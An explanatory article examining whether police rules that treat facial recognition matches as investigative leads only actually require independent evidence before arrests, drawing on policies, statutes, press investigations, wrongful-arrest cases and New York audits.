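# Do "investigative lead only" rules constrain how people act on AI outputs?

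## What is an "investigative lead only" rule?

An "investigative lead only" rule, or lead-only rule, is a policy that lets police officers use a facial recognition match to decide whom to investigate but forbids them to arrest anyone on the match alone. Facial recognition software compares a photograph of an unknown person, often a still from a security camera, with a database of photographs of known people and returns the most similar faces. An investigative lead is information that helps an investigator decide where to look but does not itself justify an arrest or other action. Under a lead-only rule, officers must treat a match much as detectives treat an anonymous tip.

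Police forces cite such rules when they defend face searches. The New York Police Department states in *Facial Recognition* (2026), a policy updated that February, that it has never arrested anyone "solely based on facial recognition results". The American Civil Liberties Union keeps a list of people whom police wrongly arrested after a face search, and ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* includes a New York case from April 2025. Both could be right, because police may have had other evidence too, in which case the arrest was not based "solely" on the search. It is therefore unclear whether the rule changes what officers do. The question also matters outside policing, because anyone who lets an AI system advise while a person decides relies on a similar instruction.

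### From camera still to detective

A search starts with a probe image, the picture of the unknown person. In New York, the detective sends it to a specialist unit with a case number, and the unit confirms that the request fits one of six permitted purposes, such as identifying a suspect or a dead body. A specialist picks the best of the submitted images and can ask for more if none is good enough. The NYPD allows the specialist to brighten, crop or rotate the image but not to alter the features of the face.

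The software then finds the face, lines it up and passes it through a neural network, which turns it into a long list of numbers called a template. The network is trained to produce similar templates for photographs of the same person and dissimilar ones for photographs of different people. To compare two faces, the software computes a similarity score from their templates. The score is not the probability that both photographs show the same person, and every vendor has its own scale. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests these algorithms, uses the example of two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. One vendor's algorithm gave the pair a score of 6803.72 and another's gave it 0.4118, though both were strong matches.

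In a police search, the software scores the probe image against every template in the database, ranks the results by score, and returns the top of the ranking as the candidate list. New York's database holds only arrest and parole photographs, and a detective who wants to search beyond it needs approval from three senior officials.

The length of the list depends on a setting. Grother contrasted two ways of running a search. In the first, which engineers call "lights out", the system returns only faces that score above a threshold, and nobody reviews the result. In an investigation, the threshold is zero, and the software returns a fixed number of faces for a person to review. His example showed eight candidates with scores from 3.142 down to 0.016, the last included because the search was set to return eight faces.

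An examiner then compares the probe image with the candidates and decides whether to report a lead. New York's examiners compare features such as eyes, ears, nose, hairline and scars. If an examiner chooses a candidate, other examiners review the choice and a supervisor approves or rejects it. If the supervisor approves, the detective receives a "possible match report", which contains the probe image and a warning that the match alone is not grounds for an arrest or a warrant. NYPD's *Facial Recognition*, an undated question-and-answer page, reports 2,510 possible matches from 9,850 requests in 2019, or about one in four.

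Some police forces review possible matches more strictly. The World Economic Forum's *A Policy Framework for Responsible Limits on Facial Recognition* (2022), written with INTERPOL and the Netherlands Police among others, describes the Dutch procedure. Examiners should know nothing about the case's background. When one of them finds a possible match, two more experts each compare the faces without seeing the other's work. If they cannot agree, detectives receive the most cautious conclusion. New York's policy requires peer review but does not require the reviewers to work blind.

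The NYPD defines a "possible match candidate" as someone who has been through the software search, visual comparison, peer review, a background investigation and a supervisor's review. Its policy still classes that person as an investigative lead only.

### Why a search returns faces when the culprit is not there

With the threshold at zero, the software returns the most similar faces in its database, however weak the resemblance. If the culprit is not in the database, every face on the list belongs to somebody else. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026) points out that the investigator has no way to know beforehand whether the culprit is in the database.

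This is easy to miss because the technology works so well under favourable conditions. Grother put his own 2004 portrait into a database with 12 million other people and searched it with ten algorithms. They ranked the portrait first, with a high score, even when the search photograph was taken ten years later in full profile. He concluded that a search with a leading algorithm will succeed every time if certain conditions are met, including that the person is in the database and the image has few quality problems. A detective with a grainy still of a stranger can't be sure that either of these conditions is met.

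Invented numbers show the size of the problem. Suppose a threshold at which two different people score as a match once in 100,000 comparisons, and a database of 250,000 photographs, one per person, none of them showing the culprit. The expected number of false matches is 250,000 × 1/100,000 = 2.5. The chance of at least one follows from a formula in NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*, where FMR is the false match rate per comparison and N the number of people in the database:

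$$1-(1-\text{FMR})^N = 1-(1-0.00001)^{250{,}000} \approx 0.92$$

So a seemingly negligible error rate gives a 92% chance that at least one innocent person scores as high as a real match might. Even if the culprit is in the database, the search still returns about 2.5 wrong people alongside the right one. A threshold a hundred times stricter would cut the expected number of wrong people to 0.025, but it would also miss more true matches, especially from poor images.

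Real systems depart from this calculation in both directions. NIST notes that a significant minority of algorithms do not work as a series of separate comparisons, and that some of these keep the false match rate steady as the database grows. Database size affects the other algorithms. When NIST ran 331,254 searches for people who were not enrolled, against databases of 1.6 million and 12 million, the wrong faces tended to score higher in the larger database because it held more people who looked alike.

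The false match rate also varies between groups of people. In Grother's results for one algorithm at a fixed threshold, two different men aged 20 to 35 matched falsely about once in 24,000 comparisons if both were born in Poland, and about once in 1,550 if both were born in Ghana. Image quality can have as large an effect. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus* cites false positive rates above 20% on poor images for systems that are nearly perfect on good ones.

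Most academic research has assumed that the person being searched for is in the database, according to *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025). The paper proposes testing this assumption when the database holds several photographs of the top candidate, by checking whether the others also rank high, as they should if the match is real. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* proposes running several algorithms and checking whether they agree on the top face, since different algorithms tend to pick different wrong people. Both methods look promising, but New York's policy doesn't require either of them.

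### Probable cause and independent evidence

Under the US Constitution, an officer needs probable cause to arrest someone or get a warrant. This means, roughly, facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe that this individual committed a crime. It is much less than the proof required at trial, and courts have declined to define it as a percentage. In many situations officers can arrest without a warrant, judging for themselves whether they have probable cause. Otherwise, an officer submits an affidavit, a sworn statement telling a judge why the warrant is justified. The judge mostly has to rely on the affidavit, and so usually won't consider facts the officer leaves out.

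Police classed a face match as a lead partly because a face, unlike fingerprints or DNA, changes with age, cosmetics, drug use or the angle of the head. The World Economic Forum gives this as one reason why the person the system proposes remains only a possible match, even after experts have compared the images. Another reason, which follows from the arithmetic above, is that a match shows only that somebody resembles the culprit, and a large database will usually contain several people who do.

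NYPD draws the legal consequence. A match does not by itself justify a stop, an arrest or a search warrant, and the detective must first establish probable cause "with other corroborating evidence". Corroboration is any further information that supports the lead. The policy does not specify how much is needed or of what kind, although it does mention a detailed background check on the candidate. (Other forces word their rules differently, and some are more specific.)

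Whether the corroboration is independent matters more. Independent evidence links a person to the crime without depending on the match or on the person's resemblance to the probe image. A fingerprint from the scene would qualify, as would phone records that place the suspect there. A second examiner's agreement would not, because that examiner is looking at the same two faces.

The hard case is the photo lineup, in which a witness looks at a set of photographs, one of them of the suspect, and tries to pick out the culprit. The search returned the suspect because of a resemblance to the culprit, so a witness may well pick an innocent suspect for the same reason, even though the choice seems like fresh evidence from someone who was there.

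To extend the invented example, suppose detectives run 100 searches, the culprit is in the database for half of them, and he always scores above the threshold when he is there. The searches produce 50 true matches and 250 false ones. Suppose also that no examiner reviews the matches, all 300 people go into lineups, and witnesses pick the real culprit 60% of the time, which makes 30 correct picks. If innocent suspects looked no more like the culprit than anyone else, witnesses might pick 5% of them, about 12 people, and a pick would be right roughly 70% of the time. If the innocent suspects are lookalikes and witnesses pick 40% of them, or 100 people, a pick is right only 23% of the time, little better than the one-in-six chance that each match was right before the lineup.

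Experimental evidence supports the worry. In *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, Argueta, Bowyer and Dhar (2026) tested lineups containing the top-ranked face from a search for someone who was not in the database. Witnesses were more likely to make a wrong identification, and more confident in it, as the database got larger. The researchers question whether such a lineup should amount to probable cause on its own.

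### Three questions about the rule

The rule can work in at least three senses. Officers can obey its wording, making no arrest based on a match alone. They can gather independent evidence, which is presumably what the people who wrote the rule intended. And the rule can reduce the number of innocent people arrested, which is the result people outside the police care about.

The answers can differ within a single case. New York detectives were looking for a man who had exposed himself to a woman in Manhattan, and an examiner picked out Trevis Williams. The examiner's report called him only a "possible match" and warned that this was "not probable cause to arrest", according to a press account in the AI Incident Database. Detectives put his photograph in a lineup of six, and the victim chose it. Police arrested Williams in April 2025 and held him for two days. According to The Chief's *NYPD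 facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*, he is 6 feet 2 inches tall and says the wanted man was 5 feet 6. The case was dismissed. On a literal reading, the detectives followed the rule, since they had a match and a witness. But the witness's choice was not independent evidence, and the man they arrested was innocent.

Each question also needs different evidence. Arrest files can show whether officers had anything besides the match, and a closer reading can show whether that evidence was independent of the match. It is much harder to establish whether the rule spares innocent people, because that requires a comparison with what would have happened without it. Wrongful arrests could also fall because the algorithms improved or detectives ran fewer searches, and many may never come to light. NYPD says on its question-and-answer page that it knows of no false arrest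 in the city based on a face match. The Legal Aid Society, whose lawyers represented Williams, told The Chief of seven wrongful arrests involving facial recognition in five years. Settling that dispute would require good records, but in November 2026 the city's Department of Investigation found gaps in NYPD's record keeping, training and oversight on facial recognition.

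## What exactly do these rules forbid?

Under any lead-only rule, a match alone is not enough for an arrest. The rules differ in what an officer must add to the match, and their wording can differ by only a word or two. The five forms below are ordered from weakest to strongest, although real documents often mix them.

### Five wordings

The weakest form of these rules is a warning on the report sent to the detective. The officer responsible for wrongly arresting Nijeer Parks in New Jersey had received one that ended "INVESTIGATIVE LEAD, NOT PROBABLE CAUSE TO MAKE AN ARREST." The ACLU of Maryland quoted it from court exhibits in a 2024 letter to the Maryland State Police. Such a warning reminds the officer of the law but doesn't specify what evidence would be enough for an arrest.

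A sole-basis ban makes the reminder binding. Under *Use of Facial Recognition*, a section of the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's policy manual, potential matches "shall not be used as the sole basis for an arrest or identification". The ban applies to identifying witnesses, victims and persons of interest as well as suspects, so it covers much more than arrests. But it sets no requirements for the second basis.

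Other forces impose a duty to investigate further. Under a Detroit policy of 2019, which the department replaced in 2024, any connection between the person and the case "must be determined through further investigation and investigative resources". This regulates effort more than evidence. An officer who investigates has complied, however little the investigation turns up. (Detroit has since inserted the word "independent" before "investigation".)

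A requirement of independent evidence sets a standard for the evidence that must accompany a match. The Maryland General Assembly's *Senate Bill 182*, which became law in 2024, starts with a sole-basis ban, then lets a match help establish probable cause only if it is supported by "additional, independently obtained evidence establishing probable cause or a positive identification".

Detroit's current directive, which the ACLU of Maryland attached to its letter as a model, has the strongest form of the rule. It bars an arrest based solely on a match "in combination with a lineup identification" and requires "additional independent reliable evidence". It also requires officers to establish probable cause by methods other than facial recognition, so a match should not contribute to probable cause in Detroit, though it can in Maryland.

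### One robbery under each wording

Suppose a man robs a corner shop and the camera above the till records his face. A search returns someone with an old arrest photograph, and an examiner reports him as a lead. The detective then gathers four things in turn:

- She compares the two photographs herself and thinks they show the same man.
- The shopkeeper picks him out of a photo lineup.
- His file gives an address less than a mile from the shop.
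- Phone records place his phone at the shop at the time of the robbery.

The table shows what each wording means, read literally, as evidence accumulates. Each column includes all the evidence in the columns to its left. The table does not cover whether a court would find probable cause, which the Constitution requires regardless of department policy.

| Wording | Match and her own comparison | Plus lineup choice | Plus nearby address | Plus phone records |
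|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed warning | Permits arrest | Permits arrest | Permits arrest | Permits arrest |
| Sole-basis ban | Unclear | Permits arrest | Permits arrest | Permits arrest |
| Duty to investigate further | Unclear | Permits arrest | Permits arrest | Permits arrest |
| Independent evidence (Maryland) | Forbids arrest | Unclear | Unclear | Permits arrest |
| Ban on match plus lineup alone (Detroit) | Forbids arrest | Forbids arrest | Probably forbids arrest | Permits arrest |

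The detective's own comparison is the weakest addition, because she is looking at the same two faces as the examiner. On a sensible reading of the Los Angeles rule, she still has only one basis for an arrest. But the wording doesn't rule out counting the software's result and her own judgement as two. She could also call her comparison further investigation, though that would be a stretch.

The different wordings lead to different results in the lineup case. The shopkeeper's choice is plainly a second basis, and running a lineup is ordinary detective work, so the arrest satisfies both a sole-basis ban and a duty to investigate further. Detroit police arrested an innocent woman, Porcha Woodruff, in much this way in 2023. According to the ACLU of Maryland, the duty to investigate further was in force at the time, and a photo lineup was the only additional step police took.

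Maryland's wording doesn't settle whether a lineup counts as "independently obtained" evidence. The phrase could describe how police got the evidence, in which case a lineup might qualify, since the shopkeeper made his own choice in a separate procedure. Or it could mean that the evidence must not depend on the match. A lineup fails that test, since police put the man in it because of the match. The second reading fits the purpose of the law better, but a detective short of time has some reason to prefer the first.

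The man's address doesn't depend on what he looks like, so it is independent evidence, but it may be weak, since plenty of innocent people live near the shop. Maryland's text is also ambiguous about whether such evidence is enough. If the additional evidence must establish probable cause by itself, an address falls far short. But that reading makes the match redundant, and the statute expressly refers to officers establishing probable cause "using facial recognition technology". If the additional evidence need only support the match, the address might be enough.

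Detroit's ban on relying solely on a match and a lineup can be evaded in the same way as an ordinary sole-basis ban. Once the detective adds the suspect's address, she has three grounds, and the ban no longer covers her case. Detroit also requires independent reliable evidence and probable cause that comes from something other than the match, and these requirements probably stop the arrest. A supervisor would still have to decide whether living near the shop is evidence that the suspect robbed it.

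The phone records would satisfy every wording of the rule, but the detective may struggle to get them. The Supreme Court has held that police need a warrant for a person's past phone location data, as the ACLU of Maryland notes in a passage on video tracking. A warrant requires probable cause, and Maryland's restriction applies to search warrants as well as arrests, according to a summary of the law in the Security Industry Association's *Nation's Strongest Regulations for Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2024). So the rule makes her look for strong evidence but also makes some of it harder to get. She would have to start with steps that need no warrant, such as asking his employer whether he was at work that night. Detroit's restriction on combining a match with a lineup is narrower, covering only arrests and requests for arrest warrants.

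### Why "sole" lets weak evidence count

A sole-basis ban forbids an officer from acting on an AI output alone, however strong that evidence is. The officer may act once there is a second ground, even one that adds almost nothing.

Some invented numbers make the problem concrete. Take a match with a one-in-six chance of being right, as in the example of 300 matches above. That is odds of 1 to 5. The strength of each new piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, meaning the probability of finding it if the man is the robber divided by the probability of finding it if he is innocent. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives the new odds:

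$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{robber})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{innocent})}$$

Suppose the detective would agree with 90% of correct matches and 80% of wrong ones, since the software picked even the wrong ones for their resemblance. The lineup figures are still 60% and 40%. The table also includes guesses for the address and the phone, and it treats each item as the only evidence added to the match.

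| Addition to the match | Probability if he is the robber | Probability if he is innocent | Likelihood ratio | Chance he is the robber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detective's own comparison | 90% | 80% | 1.125 | 18% |
| Lineup choice | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 23% |
| Nearby address | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 23% |
| Phone records | 80% | 1% | 80 | 94% |

With the match alone, the chance was about 17%. The comparison, the lineup and the address each raise it by a few points, and all three together bring it to only about 34%:

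$$\frac{1}{5} \times 1.125 \times 1.5 \times 1.5 \approx 0.51, \qquad \frac{0.51}{1+0.51} \approx 0.34$$

Even this is generous, because the formula treats the three as unrelated when the detective and the shopkeeper are both responding to the same resemblance. Yet a detective with all three has four grounds for an arrest and clearly complies with a sole-basis ban.

The address figure depends on the database, however. The 20% assumes a very local database, in which many innocent people live close to the shop. In a statewide database, perhaps 1% of people would live that close. The likelihood ratio would then be 30 and, with the same starting odds, the chance that he is the robber would be 86%. An address that is nearly worthless as evidence in one search can therefore be strong evidence in another, so a rule that dismissed addresses altogether would be a mistake.

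### Rules with the force of law

Most of the rules so far are departmental policies, which a police force can often change itself, whereas a statute binds every force in the state. Maryland's statute took effect in October 2024, and the Security Industry Association, a trade group, called it the country's strongest regulation of police facial recognition. Under it, prosecutors may use a match to establish probable cause or identity when they seek a warrant or at a preliminary hearing, but not at trial.

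The law also required the State Police to publish a model policy, which any Maryland police force must follow to use the technology. That policy, the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), contains every form of the rule except Detroit's. Each written result must carry a warning that it is not a positive identification. The policy also repeats the sole-basis ban, calls for "further investigation" and requires independently obtained evidence.

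The model policy makes the statute's ambiguities worse in two places. It shortens the key clause to "additional, independently obtained evidence" and drops the words about that evidence "establishing" probable cause, which makes it easier to argue that weak additional evidence is enough. It also requires a person authorised to use the technology to "independently" verify every lead. This is a sensible check on the match, but an officer who reads that a colleague has independently verified the lead could mistake that verification for the independent evidence the law requires.

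Maryland's reporting duties would reveal little about whether officers comply. Each force must publish how many searches it ran and how many possible matches led to further investigation. It must also audit itself every year, and the policy lists topics the audit should cover, including staff training and the disclosure of which systems and databases officers used. Neither the required figures nor the listed audit topics include the evidence officers had when they made an arrest.

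A New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The limit's effect would depend on what an officer has to put in the affidavit besides the match. If a lineup identification is enough, the limit would not prevent the corner-shop arrest.

Janoski (2026), in *NJ lawmakers want safeguards for police use of AI, facial recognition software*, reports on two other New Jersey bills that are easy to confuse with that one. They would have the attorney general study police use of facial recognition and AI and recommend statewide policies. Their sponsors want to know how police use the tools before settling on restrictions. The facial recognition bill, the New Jersey Legislature's *Assembly, No. 759* (2026), would give the attorney general six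 months to report on the technology's accuracy and feasibility. As introduced, it would also require a statewide summary of how forces use the technology to generate police reports. It would not specifically require the number of arrests that followed a match or the other evidence supporting those arrests, though the attorney general could include both.

The Constitution may already forbid what a sole-basis ban forbids. ID Tech reports that a federal judge in Kentucky ruled in November 2026 that police may not arrest someone based solely on an AI system's uncorroborated conclusion. If other courts agree, a sole-basis ban adds little to existing law, and only the stricter wordings require more of officers.

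### Should the wording leave room for discretion?

The security industry accepts a sole-basis ban, so the disagreement is about whether to go further. The Security Industry Association noted in *Maryland Set to Enact Nation's Strongest Regulations for Law Enforcement Use* (2024) that the bill matched its own principles on this point. Jake Parker, its head of government relations, praised the bill for avoiding "undue limits on investigative tools".

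There is a reasonable case for stopping there. The weight of evidence varies between investigations, as the address shows, and a detective who knows the facts can judge it better than someone drafting a policy in advance. Lineup identifications also vary in reliability. A shopkeeper who glimpsed a masked stranger is a poor witness, while a kidnapping victim who spent a day with the culprit may be a very good one, yet Detroit's rule treats their identifications the same way. And in some crimes, the only evidence is a face on camera and an eyewitness.

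A strict rule also delays some justified arrests. In the earlier lineup example, a ban on arresting people on a match and a lineup alone would delay 130 arrests, 100 of them of innocent people. That delay seems worth accepting, especially as detectives could keep looking for evidence against the other 30. But if witnesses had picked innocent suspects only 5% of the time, the ban would protect about 12 innocent people while delaying 30 justified arrests, and the choice would be harder. The case for the ban therefore depends largely on how strongly a lookalike misleads a witness. The lineup experiments by Argueta, Bowyer and Dhar suggest that lookalikes do mislead witnesses, which favours the stricter rule.

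The ACLU of Maryland responded to the case for general wording by citing what officers had done under it. It argued that warnings against relying on a match alone have long been standard and that, without clarification, they "are not effective in preventing wrongful arrests". In most of the wrongful arrests known at the time, police had received such a warning. The ACLU's letter lists six people whom police arrested on warrants based only on a false match and a mistaken human identification.

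These cases can't show how often the warnings fail, because when a detective reads the warning and drops a bad lead, no lawsuit follows. They better support the letter's narrower point. In those six cases, officers treated a witness's agreement as the extra evidence they needed, and a general warning gave them no clear reason not to. An explicit ban on doing so would remove that excuse, although an officer could still ignore it.

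The ACLU asked Maryland to adopt a slightly broader version of Detroit's wording. This version would have barred an arrest based only on a match and a "lineup or other human identification", which would also cover a shop employee recognising the suspect from a single photograph. The ACLU also wanted a supervisor to confirm that there was independent evidence against the suspect before any lineup.

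The final policy from the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center includes neither provision, but it forbids officers to tell a witness before a lineup that facial recognition picked out the suspect. That should stop the shopkeeper from deferring to the software, but the shopkeeper could still choose the suspect because of the resemblance.

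## How often do police arrest on a match without other evidence?

Nobody knows how often American police arrest someone on a face match without other evidence. Few departments keep records of their searches, and most don't have to report them. The best evidence comes from The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025), based on software logs, arrest reports and court records from departments willing to share them. It identifies 15 departments, in 12 states, that had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime.

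### What the reporters counted

The reporters used government contracts, press coverage and public records requests to identify 75 departments that use facial recognition. Of these, 40 shared records of cases in which the technology had led to an arrest. Records from 17 of the 40 had too little detail to show whether officers had tried to corroborate the match. The 15 departments are nearly two-thirds of the remaining 23.

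The reporters rightly did not count officers comparing the photographs, or showing a witness the suspect's picture, as independent evidence, since both depend on resemblance. In several cases, officers had done one or the other and had nothing else linking the suspect to the crime. Online Journalism Awards' *Arrested by AI*, which carries the newspaper's own summary of the project, describes both practices as common ways for police to "confirm" a match.

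But some lead-only rules allow the kind of arrest that the reporters counted against the departments. In the corner-shop example, a match and a lineup choice were enough to satisfy a sole-basis ban. So the 15 departments did not necessarily break their own rules. The Washington Post reports that the arrests contradicted internal policy "in most cases", and the policies it describes required officers to corroborate every lead, but a detective could argue that a witness's choice is corroboration. The study therefore shows more about whether officers gather independent evidence than about whether they obey the wording of their rules.

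Some officers treated the match as more than a tip. In one report, police called an uncorroborated result a "100% match", and in another they wrote that the software had "immediately and unquestionably" identified a suspected thief. Most departments declined to answer questions. Some denied arresting people on a match alone but offered no details or documents to support this, and others said officers can judge for themselves whether two photographs show the same person.

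### Why 15 of 23 is not an arrest rate

Fifteen of the 23 departments, or 65%, made at least one arrest without independent evidence, but this doesn't tell us what share of arrests lacked it. Suppose each of the 23 departments made 40 arrests after a match, or 920 in all. If each of the 15 made just one arrest without independent evidence, the share would be 15 of 920, or 1.6%. If the 15 never had independent evidence, it would be 600 of 920, or 65%.

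A busy department is also more likely to be among the 15, even if its officers are no more careless than anyone else's. If a fraction *p* of arrests lack independent evidence, and a department makes *n* arrests after a match, the chance that it makes at least one such arrest is:

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With *p* at 2%, the chance is about 10% for a department with 5 arrests and 64% for one with 50. So if every department had made 50 arrests, roughly two-thirds could have been on the list even though officers had independent evidence 98% of the time. The formula assumes the arrests are unrelated, which favors the police. A detective who makes one arrest without independent evidence will probably make another, and in that case the departments on the list would have several such arrests each.

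The 23 departments are also not a random sample. Departments with something to hide had reason to withhold their records or send records with little detail, and departments that keep detailed records may supervise their detectives more closely. Both would make the finding too low. The finding could also be too high, because the reporters found some departments through press coverage, and a department may get into the news because something went wrong. Detectives may also have had evidence that they didn't put in the file, in which case the reporters would have wrongly concluded that the arrest was based on the match alone.

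The missing records are probably the larger problem, because there are so many of them. Of the 75 departments, 15 had made arrests without independent evidence, the reporters found none in the records of 8, and the other 52 are unknown. The true share among the 75 could therefore be anywhere from

$$\frac{15}{75}=20\% \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{15+52}{75}\approx 89\%.$$

The 75 departments are a small share of those that use face recognition. Clearview AI, which sells a face search tool to police, has told potential investors that 3,100 departments use it.

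Investigators can corroborate matches thoroughly when they have the time and the will. After the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, federal agents used facial recognition along with phone location data and social media posts, and prosecutors won more than 1,200 convictions. Detectives also use face searches in shoplifting and cheque fraud cases, which are unlikely to get that much attention.

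### Four arrests in Florence, Kentucky

Police in Florence arrested people after a match without independent corroboration in four cases, according to documents that The Washington Post obtained. One person pleaded guilty to theft, and the other three cases were pending in January 2025. Louis Kelly, the local prosecutor, defended leaving such identifications to officers' judgement, even when AI had supplied the suspect. He wrote in an email that officers should be free to use "common sense and available methods".

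This has some merit. Detectives have always identified people from camera stills, and few people would call it a shortcut when an officer recognises a man she has arrested three times before. But a face search usually gives the officer a stranger who looks like the culprit, so her agreement that the faces match adds very little, as in the corner-shop example.

The guilty plea suggests that at least one of the four matches was right. It doesn't show that the officer had good grounds at the time, since the same practice can also lead police to a bystander. Florence police arrested at least one man, Alain Vizcay Osorio, who turned out to have been elsewhere. His lawsuit produced the Kentucky ruling of November 2026, and he may be one of the three people with pending cases. ID Tech reports that his complaint describes a department policy of treating facial recognition only as a source of leads.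 If that is accurate, Florence had a lead-only rule, but the prosecutor was satisfied with cases that rested on an officer's visual judgment, even though the prosecutor could have refused them.

The four cases don't give a rate for Florence either, without the number of arrests there that followed a match.

### Searches that never reach the arrest report

Outsiders can check what evidence supported an arrest only if they know police ran a facial recognition search, and police usually don't disclose that. The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024) drew on six months of records requests to more than 100 departments. Thirty departments provided incident reports and arrest warrants, covering more than 1,000 cases from the previous four years. Reporters searched court records for mentions of facial recognition and contacted defendants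 or their lawyers where they could. The vast majority of those they reached did not know police had used it.

Officers often wrote that they had identified the suspect "through investigative means", or credited a witness or another officer. In Pflugerville, Texas, police attributed one identification to "investigative databases". Police in Coral Springs, Florida, send every search result with a message that reads, in part, "Please do not document this investigative lead."

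Miami has better records than most places because its police have kept detailed data on their facial recognition searches since 2020. The reporters compared this data with court files. Police ran 2,500 searches over four years, and the investigations that used them led to at least 186 arrests and more than 50 convictions. Only 1 in 16 of the people arrested, about a dozen, learned that police had used facial recognition.

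Even in Miami, which keeps detailed logs, the published figures don't show how many arrests lacked independent evidence. There were about 13 searches for every arrest. Detectives may be dropping most of their leads for want of other evidence, as they're meant to under a lead-only rule, but some searches may also produce no useful candidate, and detectives may run several in one case. The 186 arrests can't all be attributed to a match either. In some of these cases the victim already knew the suspect, and police said they sometimes use the software to find a known suspect's social media accounts, though they didn't say how often.

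A few departments told the reporters that they never arrest anyone based solely on a match, and so don't have to disclose the match to the people they arrest. This makes the lead-only rule a reason to withhold the information that anyone would need to check whether police follow it. A defence lawyer who doesn't know about the search can't ask whether the other evidence was independent of it. If the file begins with a witness picking out her client from a photograph, the case looks like it started there, even though police showed the witness that photograph only because of the match.

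A Pflugerville spokeswoman said that detectives consult many databases and don't list them all. That is reasonable for most databases, but a face search, unlike a number plate lookup, can make a witness more likely to choose the wrong man from a lineup.

Police can disclose their searches when the law requires it. Colorado has required disclosure since 2022, and police in Arvada, a city near Denver, gave the reporters documents showing that they had disclosed every use since then. After seeing the newspaper's findings, Miami police promised to tell prosecutors about past and future searches, though prosecutors would still decide what to pass on to defendants. The state attorney for Miami-Dade County also told local departments to include facial recognition in public reports.

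### Counting the wrongful arrests that came to light

Yu and Wessler, of the American Civil Liberties Union, count 14 people whom US police wrongly arrested because of a false match. Their list leaves out at least two other people, Osorio and Jason Vernau. Miami police held Vernau for three days in 2024 over a fraudulent cheque, and The Washington Post included him in its own count of eight wrongful arrests in January 2025. The software had correctly identified him as the man in the video, but he was an ordinary customer, and a bank investigator had sent police the wrong clip. Vernau doesn't belong on a list of false matches, but independent evidence would have protected him too, because even a correct match doesn't show that the person in the picture committed a crime.

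That makes at least 16 cases, and there are probably more already on record. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) describes wrongful arrests in Jacksonville, Florida, though these may overlap with the ACLU's list, which includes an arrest on a warrant from Jacksonville Beach. The Chief reported a Legal Aid Society figure of seven wrongful arrests in New York over five years. Trevis Williams is the only New York case on the ACLU's list, so the other six would bring the total to at least 22 if all are confirmed.

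Any such total is a minimum. A case is counted only if the person arrested learns that police used facial recognition, shows that they were innocent, and finds a lawyer or reporter who will make the case public. Police and prosecutors rarely volunteer that they used it, and only seven states had laws explicitly requiring them to disclose it when The Washington Post checked. Innocent people who plead guilty are especially hard to count. Francisco Arteaga spent four years in jail awaiting trial for a New Jersey robbery while the NYPD refused to hand over information about the search that had helped to identify him. He eventually pleaded guilty to a reduced charge. He maintains that he is innocent and told The Washington Post that he took the plea to get back to his two children. He may be guilty, but an innocent person who took the same plea would appear in the statistics as a successful use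 of the technology.

Cases also take years to surface. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams, the fourteenth person on the ACLU's list, in June 2021, and she joined the list about five years later. Christopher Gatlin's arrest in St. Louis in August 2021 wasn't reported until January 2025. The list includes between one and three people arrested in each year from 2019 to 2025. More cases from the later years may well emerge, and nobody knows how many searches police ran each year, so the list can't show whether police have become more careful.

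What the known cases do reveal is the kind of evidence officers accepted. According to Yu and Wessler, at least seven people were arrested after a lookalike's photograph misled a witness in a lineup. In other cases, including Kimberlee Williams's, an officer's own comparison of the photographs was the only confirmation. Lazzaro (2025), in *Facial recognition systems are flawed and biased*, gives a breakdown of the newspaper's eight cases. Police failed to check alibis in six, failed to collect key evidence in five, ignored the suspect's physical characteristics in three and ignored contradictory evidence in two. (A case can appear under several headings.)

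Lazzaro describes all eight arrests as "based solely on facial recognition", which police would dispute in the cases where they had a witness. The newspaper more carefully reported that in every known case police had not independently connected the person to the crime. This is roughly what one would expect, because strong independent evidence against an innocent person is rare. That is a good reason to require such evidence, but it doesn't show how many guilty people were also arrested without it.

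### What New York's inspector general checked

Official auditors should be able to find out more than reporters, because they depend less on a department's goodwill. New York City has an inspector general for the NYPD, within the city's Department of Investigation, but the inspector general's audits concern the Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act of 2020. That city law requires the NYPD to publish a policy for each surveillance technology it uses, but doesn't require officers to have other evidence before arresting someone on a match.

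The first audit, the NYC Department of Investigation's *An Assessment of NYPD’s Response to the POST Act* (2022), examined the NYPD's response to the Act and reproduced the department's facial recognition policy in an appendix. Biometric Update's *NYPD uses obtuse language to avoid revealing what surveillance, biometrics it deploys* reports that the inspector general concluded the department had "largely complied" but needed to be clearer about what it was doing with each technology. A department could pass this kind of audit even if its detectives ignored its policies.

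The inspector general's November 2026 audit examined practice more closely. *The Chief* reports that it again found the NYPD largely in compliance with the Act, but identified weaknesses in the department's facial recognition procedures and gaps in training, oversight and record keeping. Two summaries by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, repeat figures from other outlets. CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026) reports that the NYPD's Intelligence Division ran about 26,000 searches in 2025, about a third of them without a supervisor's review. It also mentions 17 recommendations and a practice of using photographs of well-known people as stand-ins for the person sought, which department policy forbids.

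CaraComp's *Biometrics* (2026), published five days later, attributes the 26,000 searches to a different unit, the Facial Identification Section. It still places the roughly 8,700 unreviewed searches in the Intelligence Division and describes them as a third of that division's total. Since 8,700 is about a third of 26,000, the earlier account fits the numbers better. In both accounts, thousands of searches seem to have gone ahead without an approval that department policy requires.

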